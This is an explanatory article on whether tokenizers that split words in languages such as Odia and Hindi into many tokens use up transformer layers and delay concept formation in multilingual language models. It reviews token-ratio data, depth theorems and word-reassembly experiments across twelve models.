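# The layer-budget argument: does splitting words into many tokens delay concept formation in multilingual language models?

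## The argument and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work better in English than in most other languages. Much of the difference probably comes from their training text, which is largely English. According to the layer-budget argument, the way text is split up is a further cause. Before a model processes a text, a separate program splits it into pieces called tokens, and it splits the words of some languages into many more tokens than English words. The model has a fixed number of processing steps, called layers, and must use some of them to put the tokens together. On this view, the model works out the meaning of a heavily split word later than that of an English word, and has fewer layers left in which to use that meaning.

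Most models have a single token for the English word *flower*. In Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script, the word is ଫୁଲ (*phula*), which has three characters. Suppose a model has a token for *flower* but none for ଫୁଲ, and receives the three characters separately. It starts processing *flower* from one vector, a list of numbers that training has already shaped by the contexts in which the word occurs. It starts processing ଫୁଲ from three vectors, one each for the consonant *ph*, the vowel sign *u* and the consonant *l*. Each of these characters occurs in many words and means nothing by itself. The model has to combine all three before it can represent "flower", and after that it could in principle process both words in the same way. The argument concerns the layers that pass before the model has combined the characters.

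### Tokens and how to count them

The units are called tokens, and the program that produces them is a tokenizer. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent strings end up as whole tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. Since the sample usually contains far more English than Odia, the vocabulary is likely to include *flower* but not ଫୁଲ.

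When a character is missing from the vocabulary, many tokenizers use byte fallback, which represents the character by its bytes in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. A Latin letter takes one byte, while an Odia or Hindi character takes three. The three characters of ଫୁଲ therefore take nine bytes, and the word can become anywhere from one to nine tokens, depending on which merges the tokenizer has learned. *Flower* has six letters, so it can become at most six tokens.

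Two measures describe the resulting fragmentation. Fertility is the mean number of tokens per word that a tokenizer produces for a language. The token ratio is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English version. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) computed this ratio for 111 languages on a set of parallel translations, using the tokenizer of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of their values follow, where "resources" means the amount of text and data that exists for a language.

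| Language | Script | Resources | Token ratio (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | Odia | low | 9.79 |
| Burmese | Burmese | low | 9.02 |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | low | 6.80 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | high | 4.46 |
| Persian | Arabic | high | 2.62 |
| Scottish Gaelic | Latin | low | 2.41 |
| Hungarian | Latin | high | 2.13 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | high | 1.43 |

Longer texts do not explain these numbers, because nearly all the translations outside Chinese, Japanese and Korean had between 0.9 and 1.3 times as many characters as the English. Script predicted the ratio better than resources did, as the rows for Hindi and Scottish Gaelic illustrate. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese, yet fragments them more than Māori and Amharic, which it does not support. Mehta and colleagues found lower ratios for several languages in the newer Qwen3.5-4B, but non-Latin scripts were still at a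 disadvantage.

*Languages are Modalities* (2025) shows how much script alone can raise the token count. With the LLaMA tokenizer, one sentence took 16 tokens in English. Its Khmer version took 35 tokens in Latin transliteration and about three times as many, 104, in Khmer script.

Fertility suits the layer-budget argument better, since a model has to reassemble words, not texts. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) reports fertilities of 1.3 for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It reports 7.5 for Hindi with the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The Hindi figure is high because of the tokenizer, not the language. On the same Hindi text, GPT-2's tokens covered 1.7 bytes on average, little more than half a character, while those of Google's Gemma 3 covered 9.3. Dividing 7.5 by the ratio of 9.3 to 1.7 gives Gemma 3 a Hindi fertility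 of about 1.4, close to the English value for gpt-oss. If the argument is right, then, it applies to particular pairs of language and tokenizer, and a Hindi speaker could avoid the delay by changing models.

Gubler warns against comparing fertilities across languages, because scripts differ in bytes per character and languages differ in what counts as a word. (For Thai and Khmer, which do not put spaces between words, the benchmark counts tokens per character.) The token ratio avoids the second problem but mixes two things, as a little algebra shows:

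$$\text{token ratio} = \frac{\text{fertility in the language}}{\text{fertility in English}} \times \frac{\text{number of words in the language}}{\text{number of words in English}}$$

A language that packs more into each word can have a high fertility and a moderate token ratio. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) gives the example of a single Arabic word that means "and they will recognize it". Splitting such a word into several tokens may help a model if the splits fall between meaningful parts. A tokenizer built to respect those parts produced more tokens for this word than LLaMA 3.1's tokenizer did. The number of pieces a model has to reassemble therefore doesn't show how hard the reassembly is.

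### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and changes these vectors in a fixed sequence of layers. Llama-2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, has 32, 40 or 80 of them depending on the size. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, express the work of layer $j$ at position $i$ as an addition:

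$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + \Delta_i^{(j)}$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at that position after the layer, and $\Delta_i^{(j)}$ is what the layer computes from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. Each layer adds its $\Delta_i^{(j)}$ to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

The layer's computation has two parts. Attention assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, then brings a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the Odia example, attention could bring information about *ph* and *u* to the position of *l*, and the feed-forward block could turn the combination into something like the vector of a known word.

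Attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at *ph* can't contain information about the *l* that follows. The last fragment of a word is the earliest position where the model can represent the whole word. Splitting a word into more fragments gives the model more positions to process in parallel but no more layers, and a step that depends on another step's result has to happen in a later layer. The model can therefore run short of layers even when it has enough computation overall.

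After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the answer position. It multiplies the vector by an output matrix $U$, which has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The logit lens, which a blogger under the name nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operation to a vector from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last:

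$$P\left(x_{i+1} = t \mid h_i^{(j)}\right) = \frac{\exp\left(u_t \cdot h_i^{(j)}\right)}{\sum_{t'} \exp\left(u_{t'} \cdot h_i^{(j)}\right)}$$

With this method, Wendler and colleagues found that when Llama-2 translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, its middle layers gave the English *flower* a high probability before the Chinese word became more probable. They decided against the tuned lens, a variant with a trained correction for each layer. The correction is trained to bring each layer's reading closer to the model's final output, which would have removed the English intermediate they were looking for.

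The layer-budget argument is about the words a model reads, whereas the logit lens tracks the word it is about to write. Much confusion comes from mistaking a delay in one for a delay in the other. The lens shows which token the model would write next if the computation stopped at a given layer. If a model answers in Odia and the Odia word appears only in late layers, the meaning of the Odia words in the question may still have formed early.

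Activation patching tests what a vector does by copying it from one run of the model into another and observing how the output changes. To find the layer where fragments become words, Mehta and colleagues took a fragment's vector from a given layer and substituted it for each X in a second prompt of the form "In English: X, X, X,". If the model continued with the complete word, the vector must have contained it. The tokenizer had split the name *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*. The first-layer vector at *ay* produced *Lay*, and the fifth-layer vector at *la* produced the full name.

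### Three stages of multilingual processing

The idea that languages share processing assumes that a multilingual model works in three stages. In this picture, the early layers convert the input language into concepts, the middle layers work on those concepts, and the late layers convert the result into words of the output language. Wendler and colleagues describe these stages in terms of an input space, a concept space and an output space. Their evidence suggests that the concept space lies closer to English than to other languages, but the three-stage picture does not depend on that.

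Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, give the picture a quantitative form. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and decomposed the models' feed-forward computations into features, which are recurring patterns that tend to respond to one kind of content. For each feature $f$ they computed

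$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is language $l$'s share of the text sequences that activate the feature. The value is zero for a feature that responds to one language only and highest for a feature that responds to all five equally. In the twelve-layer models it was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. A model that had seen no English at all showed the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6.

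The curve was flat in the same study's four-layer models. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the three stages need a model of a certain minimum size. That would fit the idea of a layer budget, but the four-layer models were also trained on different material (simple stories instead of web text). The stages are not cleanly separate, since the first layer sometimes already connected words with the same meaning across languages when the tokenizer had left those words whole.

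### The four links

With these terms in place, the layer-budget argument is a chain of four claims:

1. A model must reassemble the fragments of a word before it can use the word's meaning.
2. Reassembly takes layers, and heavier fragmentation takes more of them.
3. The concept therefore forms later in an over-segmented language, one that needs many more tokens than English for the same content.
4. Fewer layers remain for the processing that languages share, and the model performs worse as a result.

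The last claim depends on how many layers are left after the concept forms. If a model has $L$ layers, forms the concept at layer $c$ and needs $o$ layers to convert the result into output, then $L - c - o$ layers remain for work on the concept. According to the argument, fragmentation raises $c$ but leaves $L$ and $o$ unchanged. This causes harm only if too few layers remain for the task. A model may have slack, meaning that reassembly can finish some layers late without delaying any later step. It may also begin the shared processing on words it has already reassembled while others are still incomplete. Concepts could then form later in Odia without any loss.

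Patching experiments of the *Layla* type can test whether reassembly happens at all, as can experiments that deliberately split ordinary English words and look for the point at which the whole word reappears. The same experiments measure how many layers reassembly takes, which can be compared with the calculated minimum. Testing whether the concept forms later in an over-segmented language requires comparing the same concept in two languages. Patching suits this because it can show the layer at which a vector from one language begins to take effect in another. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used it to identify concept representations that do not depend on the language. Lens readings are weaker evidence here because the word being read is easily confused with the word being written.

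The claim of harm is the hardest to test. Odia has the highest token ratio in the table above, but there is also little Odia text to train on, and a low score in Odia could come from either. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the model and the language fixed and changing only the splitting. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) did this for a multilingual test of science questions and found that scores generally fell as the splits became finer, with larger losses in languages such as Basque and Hungarian. This fits the argument, but a model trained on one split of a word may do worse on an unfamiliar split for reasons unrelated to running out of layers.

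### Who makes the argument

No published paper appears to defend the whole argument, but informal versions have appeared online. In *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, Kamali (2026) writes that the middle layers do the reconstruction that the tokenizer makes necessary, using "a shared budget". He counts layer depth among the things that bad tokenization uses up, and concludes that less remains for reasoning. Much of the same text appeared eight days later as *The Hidden Tax Your LLM Pays for Bad Tokenization* (2026), so the two posts are effectively one source. Kamali, who builds language models for Moroccan Arabic and Amazigh, concedes that no single study has traced the path from badly placed cuts to worse reasoning. He does cite the finding that larger models partly recover from bad tokenization. However, larger models have wider vectors and more parameters as well as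 more layers, so this finding doesn't show that depth is what helps them recover.

The idea of a depth budget has a more rigorous source in work that is not about languages. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and DeepSeek, argue that a transformer uses several early layers to resolve a common name of several tokens, "wasting valuable sequential depth on trivial operations". Their module, Engram, looks up short sequences of recent tokens in a large table, scales the stored vector by how well it fits the context, and adds it to the residual stream. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a baseline of equal size and training compute by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a test of reasoning. The larger gain on reasoning is what one would expect if the lookup had freed layers for other work, which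 is how Cheng and colleagues interpret it. They add that Engram frees attention for distant context, which could account for part of the gain. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that a model released since then, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15.

The closest published statement of the argument for languages comes from Harrasse and colleagues, who write that a tokenizer bias towards English "forces early layers to specialize in word reassembly". In their twelve-layer models, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was trained on equal amounts of all five languages, and the layers up to layer 3 were reassembling words. Counting from layer 0, that is up to four layers, or a third of the model. Four layers would be only a twentieth of the largest Llama-2, so the effect on larger models depends heavily on whether the number of layers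 needed for reassembly grows with the model's depth or stays constant. Results from twelve-layer models cannot settle this. Harrasse and colleagues did not test whether having fewer layers left after reassembly hurt performance on Arabic. Besides the tokenizer, they attribute poor performance to weak clusters of shared features in the middle layers and weak language-specific features in the late ones. When they trained the models further on Arabic, German or Chinese, the largest changes occurred in the late layers, where the model converts concepts into words.

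## How many layers reassembly should cost in theory

Let $S$ be the number of layers left for shared processing. Putting $r$, the number of layers a model takes to reassemble a word, in place of $c$, the layer at which the concept forms, gives

$$S = L - r - o$$

As before, $L$ is the total number of layers and $o$ is the number that produce the output. The values of $r$ and $c$ are equal if the meaning is available as soon as the word is complete. If a model needs a few more layers to get from the word to its meaning, it presumably needs them for English words too, so the difference between the languages stays the same.

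The values in the following table are invented for illustration. Output takes up a quarter of each model's layers.

| $L$ | $o$ | $r$, English word | $r$, heavily split word | $S$, English word | $S$, heavily split word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| 32 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 18 | 18% |
| 80 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 58 | 54 | 7% |
| 80 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 55 | 45 | 18% |

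If reassembly takes a fixed number of layers, the argument predicts much less harm in deeper models. The same four extra layers take up more than half of $S$ in the 12-layer model but only 7% in the 80-layer model. If reassembly takes a fixed share of the depth, as in the last row, the 80-layer model loses the same share of $S$ as the 32-layer one. The evidence so far favours a fixed number. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that split English words were largely reassembled by the same layer in models of 16, 24 and 32 layers from one family. The percentages are shares of layers, though, so a model that loses 18% of $S$ could lose no accuracy or far more than 18%.

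### From tokens to layers

When a word is split into nine tokens, attention at the last token reaches every earlier position, so a single layer could in principle collect the other eight tokens at once. The number of layers needed would grow with the number of tokens if each layer added only one token to what the previous layer had combined. Nine tokens would then need eight layers.

Merging in pairs lies between these extremes. In the first round, every position combines its own token with the one before it. In the second, it reads the position two places back, which already covers two tokens, so its window grows to four. In the third, it reads four places back and covers eight. The window doubles each time, so $k$ tokens need $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up.

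| Tokens in the word | Example | Rounds, one token at a time | Rounds, in pairs | Rounds, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *flower* as a whole token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ଫୁଲ as characters | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | *flower* as letters | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | ଫୁଲ as bytes | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose each round takes one layer. In the 32-layer model above, a word that is a single token has $r = 0$ and $S = 24$. Splitting it into nine tokens would use up 33% of those 24 layers if the model added one token at a time, 17% if it merged them in pairs, and 4% if it collected them all at once. The argument therefore depends heavily on which method a model uses.

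Pairwise merging also turns large differences in token counts between languages into smaller differences in the number of rounds. Multiplying the tokens per word by any factor adds the base-2 logarithm of that factor to the number of rounds, regardless of the original count. If token ratios roughly track fertility, Odia's ratio of 9.79 would add about 3.3 rounds and Hindi's ratio of 4.46 about 2.2. Odia text needs more than twice as many tokens as Hindi text, but its words would be complete only about one round later.

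### What the theorems on depth cover

Several theoretical papers have worked out how many layers a transformer needs to combine information from many positions. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to reassembly. It studies sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last $k$ symbols. A transformer can predict such a sequence by collecting the last $k$ symbols at one position, much as it would collect the fragments of a word, and then finding earlier places where the same $k$ symbols occurred.

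Rajaraman and colleagues first considered attention-only models. An attention layer usually has several heads, which are separate attention computations run in parallel. With one head per layer, the pairwise scheme works, and the necessary depth grows only with the logarithm of $k$. With $k$ heads in the first layer, two layers are enough, because each head can read the symbol at one fixed distance. More generally, if attention depends only on position, not content, a layer with $H$ heads can widen the window by a factor of at most $H + 1$. A layer with 32 heads could then cover 33 tokens, more than almost any word has.

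Their main result is that three layers can handle any $k$ with only one head each, if the model also has feed-forward blocks and layer normalization (a step that rescales each vector). The attention weights double from one position to the next. In the sequence *a*, *b*, *a*, with weights 1, 2 and 4, the total for *a* is 5, or 101 in binary, and the total for *b* is 2, or 010. The binary digits record where each symbol occurred, so one head in one layer stores all the symbols and their order. The other layers compare this record with earlier parts of the sequence, which is unnecessary for a word the model learned in training. Longer windows require more numerical precision, but nine tokens is a short window. In Rajaraman and colleagues' experiments, trained three-layer models with one head per layer came close to the best possible predictions for $k$ up to 8, the largest value tested.

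Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly, using either one layer of $n - 1$ heads or $n - 1$ layers of one head each. An n-gram model is a table that lists the probabilities of the next token for every sequence of $n - 1$ preceding tokens. Their proofs use forms of attention that can ignore most positions completely, which ordinary attention can only approximate. Recognizing a word from its fragments is also a lookup, so the result suggests that a model with many heads does not need many layers for it.

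These results show that few layers can be enough. The layer-budget argument would need a proof that reassembly takes at least a certain number of layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) comes closest to one. In its task, a model looks up the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol that followed it, and repeats this $k$ times. A transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers can perform all the steps, even though they seem to have to happen in order. Trained models fit this formula, learning the task up to $k = 4$ with four layers, up to 8 with five, and up to 16 with six.

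Sanford and colleagues also proved that the depth must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of $k$, but the proof assumes an unproven conjecture about parallel computing and two conditions that words do not meet. The input must be long, with $k$ growing along with it, and the width of the vectors times the number of heads must stay below $k$. A word has perhaps nine fragments, while each vector in the smallest Llama-2 contains 4,096 numbers. Sanford and colleagues point out that depth has no advantage when a vector is wide enough to hold the whole input, since one feed-forward computation could then do the rest. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends the lower bound to a broader class of tasks, again only under the conjecture and for models whose width is much smaller than the length of their input.

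*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a larger estimate. It proves that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough to recognize strings of $n$ symbols from any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading from left to right. Any finite list of words is a regular language, so the result covers the recognition of split words. For a nine-byte word, this is 21 layers, which would leave $S = 3$ in the 32-layer example. However, the bound also covers the hardest regular languages, and a list of short words is among the easiest.

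Their experiments support a lower figure. They trained transformers on a task with 60 possible symbols, each standing for a way of rearranging five objects. After each symbol, the model had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. A single misread symbol makes every later answer wrong. The depth the models needed followed the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

where $n$ is the longest sequence a model handled with at least 95% accuracy. The shallowest models had six layers, which on this line corresponds to about 23 symbols. For a word of eight tokens the formula gives a negative depth, so it can't be used to estimate $r$. It does suggest that six layers are ample for combining nine symbols exactly, even when every one of them matters.

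Merrill and Sabharwal also discuss proofs that a transformer of fixed depth cannot recognize all regular languages (assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory). These proofs concern strings of unlimited length, so they don't apply to words.

None of this guarantees that a real language model reassembles words quickly. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal's models were trained on a single task with 100 million sequences, whereas a language model may see a rare Odia word only a few times. The theorems also account for the rounds of communication between positions more carefully than for the computation within each position. Sanford and colleagues, for example, allow the feed-forward computation to be any function. Real feed-forward blocks are limited in size and must store a very large number of words, so a model may spread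 that work over several layers. This could be why *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) found that most split English words were complete after three to five layers but some only after fifteen. A long delay in a real model would therefore more likely come from difficulty recognizing the word than from the number of its tokens.

### Layers that do two jobs

In the formula for $S$, layers 1 to $r$ only reassemble words, and shared processing begins at layer $r + 1$. The transformer architecture doesn't enforce this division. Each layer adds the output of many attention heads and thousands of feed-forward units to the residual stream, and some of these can combine fragments while others in the same layer do something else.

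Busigin and Pinter provide some evidence that this happens. They copied the attention output of one early layer of Llama-2 from one run to another and measured how far the final representation moved towards that of the first run. It moved 51% of the way when the runs contained differently split words, and 6% when they contained pairs of whole words, such as *the cat* and *a cat*. The layer therefore carries information between whole words as well as between fragments, although its effect on fragments is about eight times larger. Three heads accounted for most of the effect on split words, which leaves the others available for other work. A head that processes fragments can't process something else at the same position, so sharing a layer reduces the capacity within it, but wider layers could make up for this without adding depth.

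The model also processes positions in parallel, so if a sentence contains ten split words, it reassembles all ten in the same early layers. This makes $r$ the number of layers the slowest word needs, not the sum over the sentence. A longer Odia text takes more computation in total, but its length does not make concepts form in later layers. When some words are complete before others, only a step that combines an early word with a late one is delayed.

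Finally, $S$ counts the layers in a single pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering goes through all $L$ layers again for each token it writes. Sanford and colleagues note that a transformer with a given number of intermediate tokens corresponds to a sequential model that is deeper by that factor. Losing four layers should therefore matter less when a model reasons in writing, provided it can write down the result that it reached too late in the pass to use.

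### Slack

A model's slack depends on when a later step needs the word. Suppose a model is answering a question about a word, and the answer position reads that word at layer 15. Attention in layer 15 uses the vectors that layer 14 produced, so the word has to be ready by the end of layer 14. It makes no difference whether reassembly ended at layer 2 or layer 6, unless the model needs the layers in between to enrich the word, that is, to add information about it to the vector at its last fragment.

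Let $t$ be the layer at which the answer position reads the word and $e$ the number of layers that enrichment takes. The slack is then

$$s = (t - 1) - r - e$$

and a delay of $d$ layers costs the model only $\max(0, d - s)$ layers. For $t = 15$, an English word with $r = 2$, and a delay of four layers, this gives:

| Layers needed for enrichment ($e$) | Slack ($s$) | Layers lost to a delay of four |
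|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 |

The formula for $S$ assumes the full loss of four layers, which occurs only when there is no slack. With ten layers of enrichment, the answer position could read the word at layer 17 instead of 15 and lose two layers. Or it could still read the word at layer 15, before enrichment is complete, which might make the answer worse.

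Slack depends on the task as much as on the language. It is probably smallest when the model has to continue a text directly after a split word. The last fragment is then also the answer position, so the model has to reassemble the word, work out what follows and prepare the output there. Slack is probably larger in a translation task, where the word to be translated comes several tokens before the answer position and the model may need little more than its basic meaning.

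A defender of the argument can reply that the layers after reassembly are there for enrichment. To say in which country a river lies, a model has to recognize the river's name and then recall a fact about it. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which feed-forward layers added associated information to the tokens of a name. If this recall takes most of the layers between reassembly and reading, slack is close to zero. The harm should be greatest for questions that chain two facts, because the model cannot look up the second until it has found the first.

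Each layer has its own weights, so if a model has stored a fact only in layer 4, it can't retrieve that fact for a name that is complete at layer 6, however many layers remain. Late assembly would then make the model miss particular facts, besides leaving fewer layers for processing. Much depends on whether models keep copies of a fact in several layers. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that a model may store a word in more than one layer, and if the same is true of facts, the model could still retrieve the fact from a later layer. The layer-budget argument is therefore most plausible for recall of facts and least plausible for simple understanding of common words.

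### Predictions

The calculations lead to predictions that five kinds of evidence can check:

1. Experiments that split English words on purpose can measure how $r$ changes with the number of tokens. The argument is strong if each additional token costs a full layer or more, and weak if the cost levels off, as the theorems allow. Models of different depths can show whether $r$ is a fixed number of layers or a fixed share.
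2. In heavily fragmented languages, the complete word should appear at its last fragment later than in English. If models merge in pairs and each round takes one layer, the delay should be about two layers for Hindi and three for Odia. A much longer delay would have to come from something other than the number of tokens, such as a lack of training text.
3. In lens readings, a delay that comes from reassembly should depend on how the tokenizer splits the input. If the target-language onset, the layer at which a lens first shows the word in the language the model is about to write, shifts when only the output language changes, slow reassembly of the input is not the cause.
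4. When researchers patch a concept from one language into another, a concept from an over-segmented language should start to take effect at a later layer than the same concept from English. The gap should be about as large as the difference in $r$.
5. In performance tests that keep the model and the language fixed, finer splitting should do the most damage to tasks with little slack, such as questions that chain two facts. If $r$ is a fixed number of layers, deeper models should lose less. Equal losses on easy and multi-step tasks would suggest that the unfamiliar splits are the problem, not a shortage of layers.

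## Experiments that split English words on purpose

Researchers can directly measure $r$, the number of layers that reassembly takes, by splitting English words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole. For example, Llama-2 has a single token for *table*, but its vocabulary also contains *ta* and *ble*. A researcher can give the model those two tokens instead and compare what it computes in each case. This changes only the number of tokens and keeps the language, spelling and meaning the same.

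Busigin and Pinter ran this comparison on 8,933 English words in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, which has 32 layers. In the main experiments, they gave the model each word without any context, so the fragments were the only input.

### Telling whether a word has come back together

Their measure of success is canonicity. It compares the vector at the last fragment of the split word with the vector at the single token of the whole word, both from the second-to-last layer:

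$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{whole}} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity compares the model's vector for the split word with its vector for the whole word. It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, which means the model has formed the same representation from the pieces as from the whole word. Busigin and Pinter avoid the last layer because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

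Similar vectors don't guarantee that the model treats the words alike, so the researchers also compared its next-token predictions. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% among the lowest fifth.

A split between meaningful parts can be harder for a model to undo than a meaningless one. *Ad* + *vanced* led to nearly the same predictions as *advanced*, but after *advance* + *d*, the model predicted *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. *Sh* + *own* had a canonicity of 0.96, while *show* + *n* had only 0.29. Busigin and Pinter chose some of these examples for their contrast. Splits seem to be especially hard to undo when the final fragment often begins other words.

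### What attention and the feed-forward block contribute

To find out which model components reassemble split words, Busigin and Pinter paired words that share a token when split. *Poor* and *error* can both end in the token *or*. The model reassembled *po* + *or* well (canonicity 0.91) and *err* + *or* badly (0.48). Since the last token is the same, the vectors at that position can differ only because of the token before it, and only attention can carry information from that token to the last position.

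They ran the model on *err* + *or*, but replaced the output of one component at the position of *or* with its output from the *po* + *or* run. Then they let the model finish and measured how similar the result was to the whole word *poor*. The effect of the replacement is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

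The $c$ values are similarities to *poor* in the patched run, the unpatched *err* + *or* run, and the *po* + *or* run. When Busigin and Pinter patched the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero), the average similarity over all such pairs rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split. This closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component did. Patching in attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

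In the other set of pairs, the two words share their first token, as *folder* and *food* do when both start with *fo*. Attention in layer 1 brings almost the same vector to the last position in both runs, and patching it closed 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the feed-forward block in layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal about the earlier token to the last fragment, and the feed-forward block combines it with the fragment's own vector. The signal is faint, since the vectors that the three most important attention heads write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the whole word's input vector. Most of the word's representation thus has to come from the combination.

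For two-token words, this happens almost entirely in the first few layers. When Busigin and Pinter deleted layer 1's feed-forward output at the last fragment, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Deleting layer 0's output there lowered it by a similar amount, but deleting the output of any single layer after layer 3 left it above 0.93. No single later layer is therefore necessary, though several could do overlapping work that would show only if they were deleted together.

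### What each further token costs

For longer words, Busigin and Pinter used splits of up to six tokens and paired words that differ only in the first token, such as *ant* + *ic* + *ipa* + *tion* and *part* + *ic* + *ipa* + *tion*. This is the hardest case, because the information that distinguishes the words must move all the way from the first token to the last. They copied the whole residual-stream vector at the last token from the successful run into the failed one, at the output of one layer at a time. If the copy closes most of the gap between the runs, the last token has received most of what it needs from the rest of the word by that layer.

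In Llama-2-7B, the copy closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The third token accounted for about three of the four extra layers, and each token after that added less than one layer. The delay also depends on distance. When three-token words differed only in the middle token, the model reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

The middle tokens help limit the harm from splitting a word. To test this, Busigin and Pinter worked in the opposite direction, replacing the vectors at the middle positions of the successful run with those from the failed run. The tokens at these positions are the same in both runs, so any harm to the last fragment must come from changing the information that the middle positions had picked up from the first token. Each middle position passed this information on over two or three layers, starting about one layer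 later for each position further along the word.

The last fragment can read from all the middle positions, so it doesn't depend on a strict chain of this kind, which would need a full layer per token. The middle positions also partly substitute for each other. In five-token words, damaging all of them together lowered canonicity by up to 21%, 1.6 times the sum of the drops from damaging them one by one. Longer words have more of these parallel routes, and Busigin and Pinter use this to explain why each extra token requires fewer additional layers as words get longer.

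Merging tokens in pairs would take one more round when a word goes from two tokens to three, none from three to four, and one more from four to six. Over the same steps, Llama-2-7B needed three more layers, then none, then one. The increases come at the same steps, but the first is larger than pairwise merging predicts. A round may take more than one layer when the model has to recognize a new combination of tokens as well as collect them.

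In a 32-layer model that reserves eight layers for output, the four extra layers are about a fifth of the layers that a two-token word leaves for shared processing. Most of that loss occurs when a word goes from two tokens to three. If the same were true in other languages, a language with three tokens per word would lose almost as many layers as one with six, and token ratios would greatly exaggerate the differences between over-segmented languages.

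### Twelve models

How much splitting a word delays a model depends on how the model represents token order. GPT-2 and other older models add a learned vector for each absolute position. Llama, Gemma and most other recent open models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that their match depends on the distance between the tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to that distance. Busigin and Pinter repeated the measurement in twelve models and found that attention and feed-forward blocks played the same roles in all of them, but at very different depths. The last three columns give the layer by which the copy closed 80% of the gap.

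| Model | Layers | Position encoding | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia (three sizes) | 16, 24, 32 | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | learned | 7 | 10 | 11 |
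| GPT-2 Large | 36 | learned | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter report that two-token words take 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 in models with learned positions. Four-token words take until layer 5 or 6 in the rotary models and until layers 11 to 17 in the others. In OPT-1.3B, a four-token word is not ready until halfway through the layers. The layer budget therefore seems a much more serious concern for models like OPT-1.3B than for Llama.

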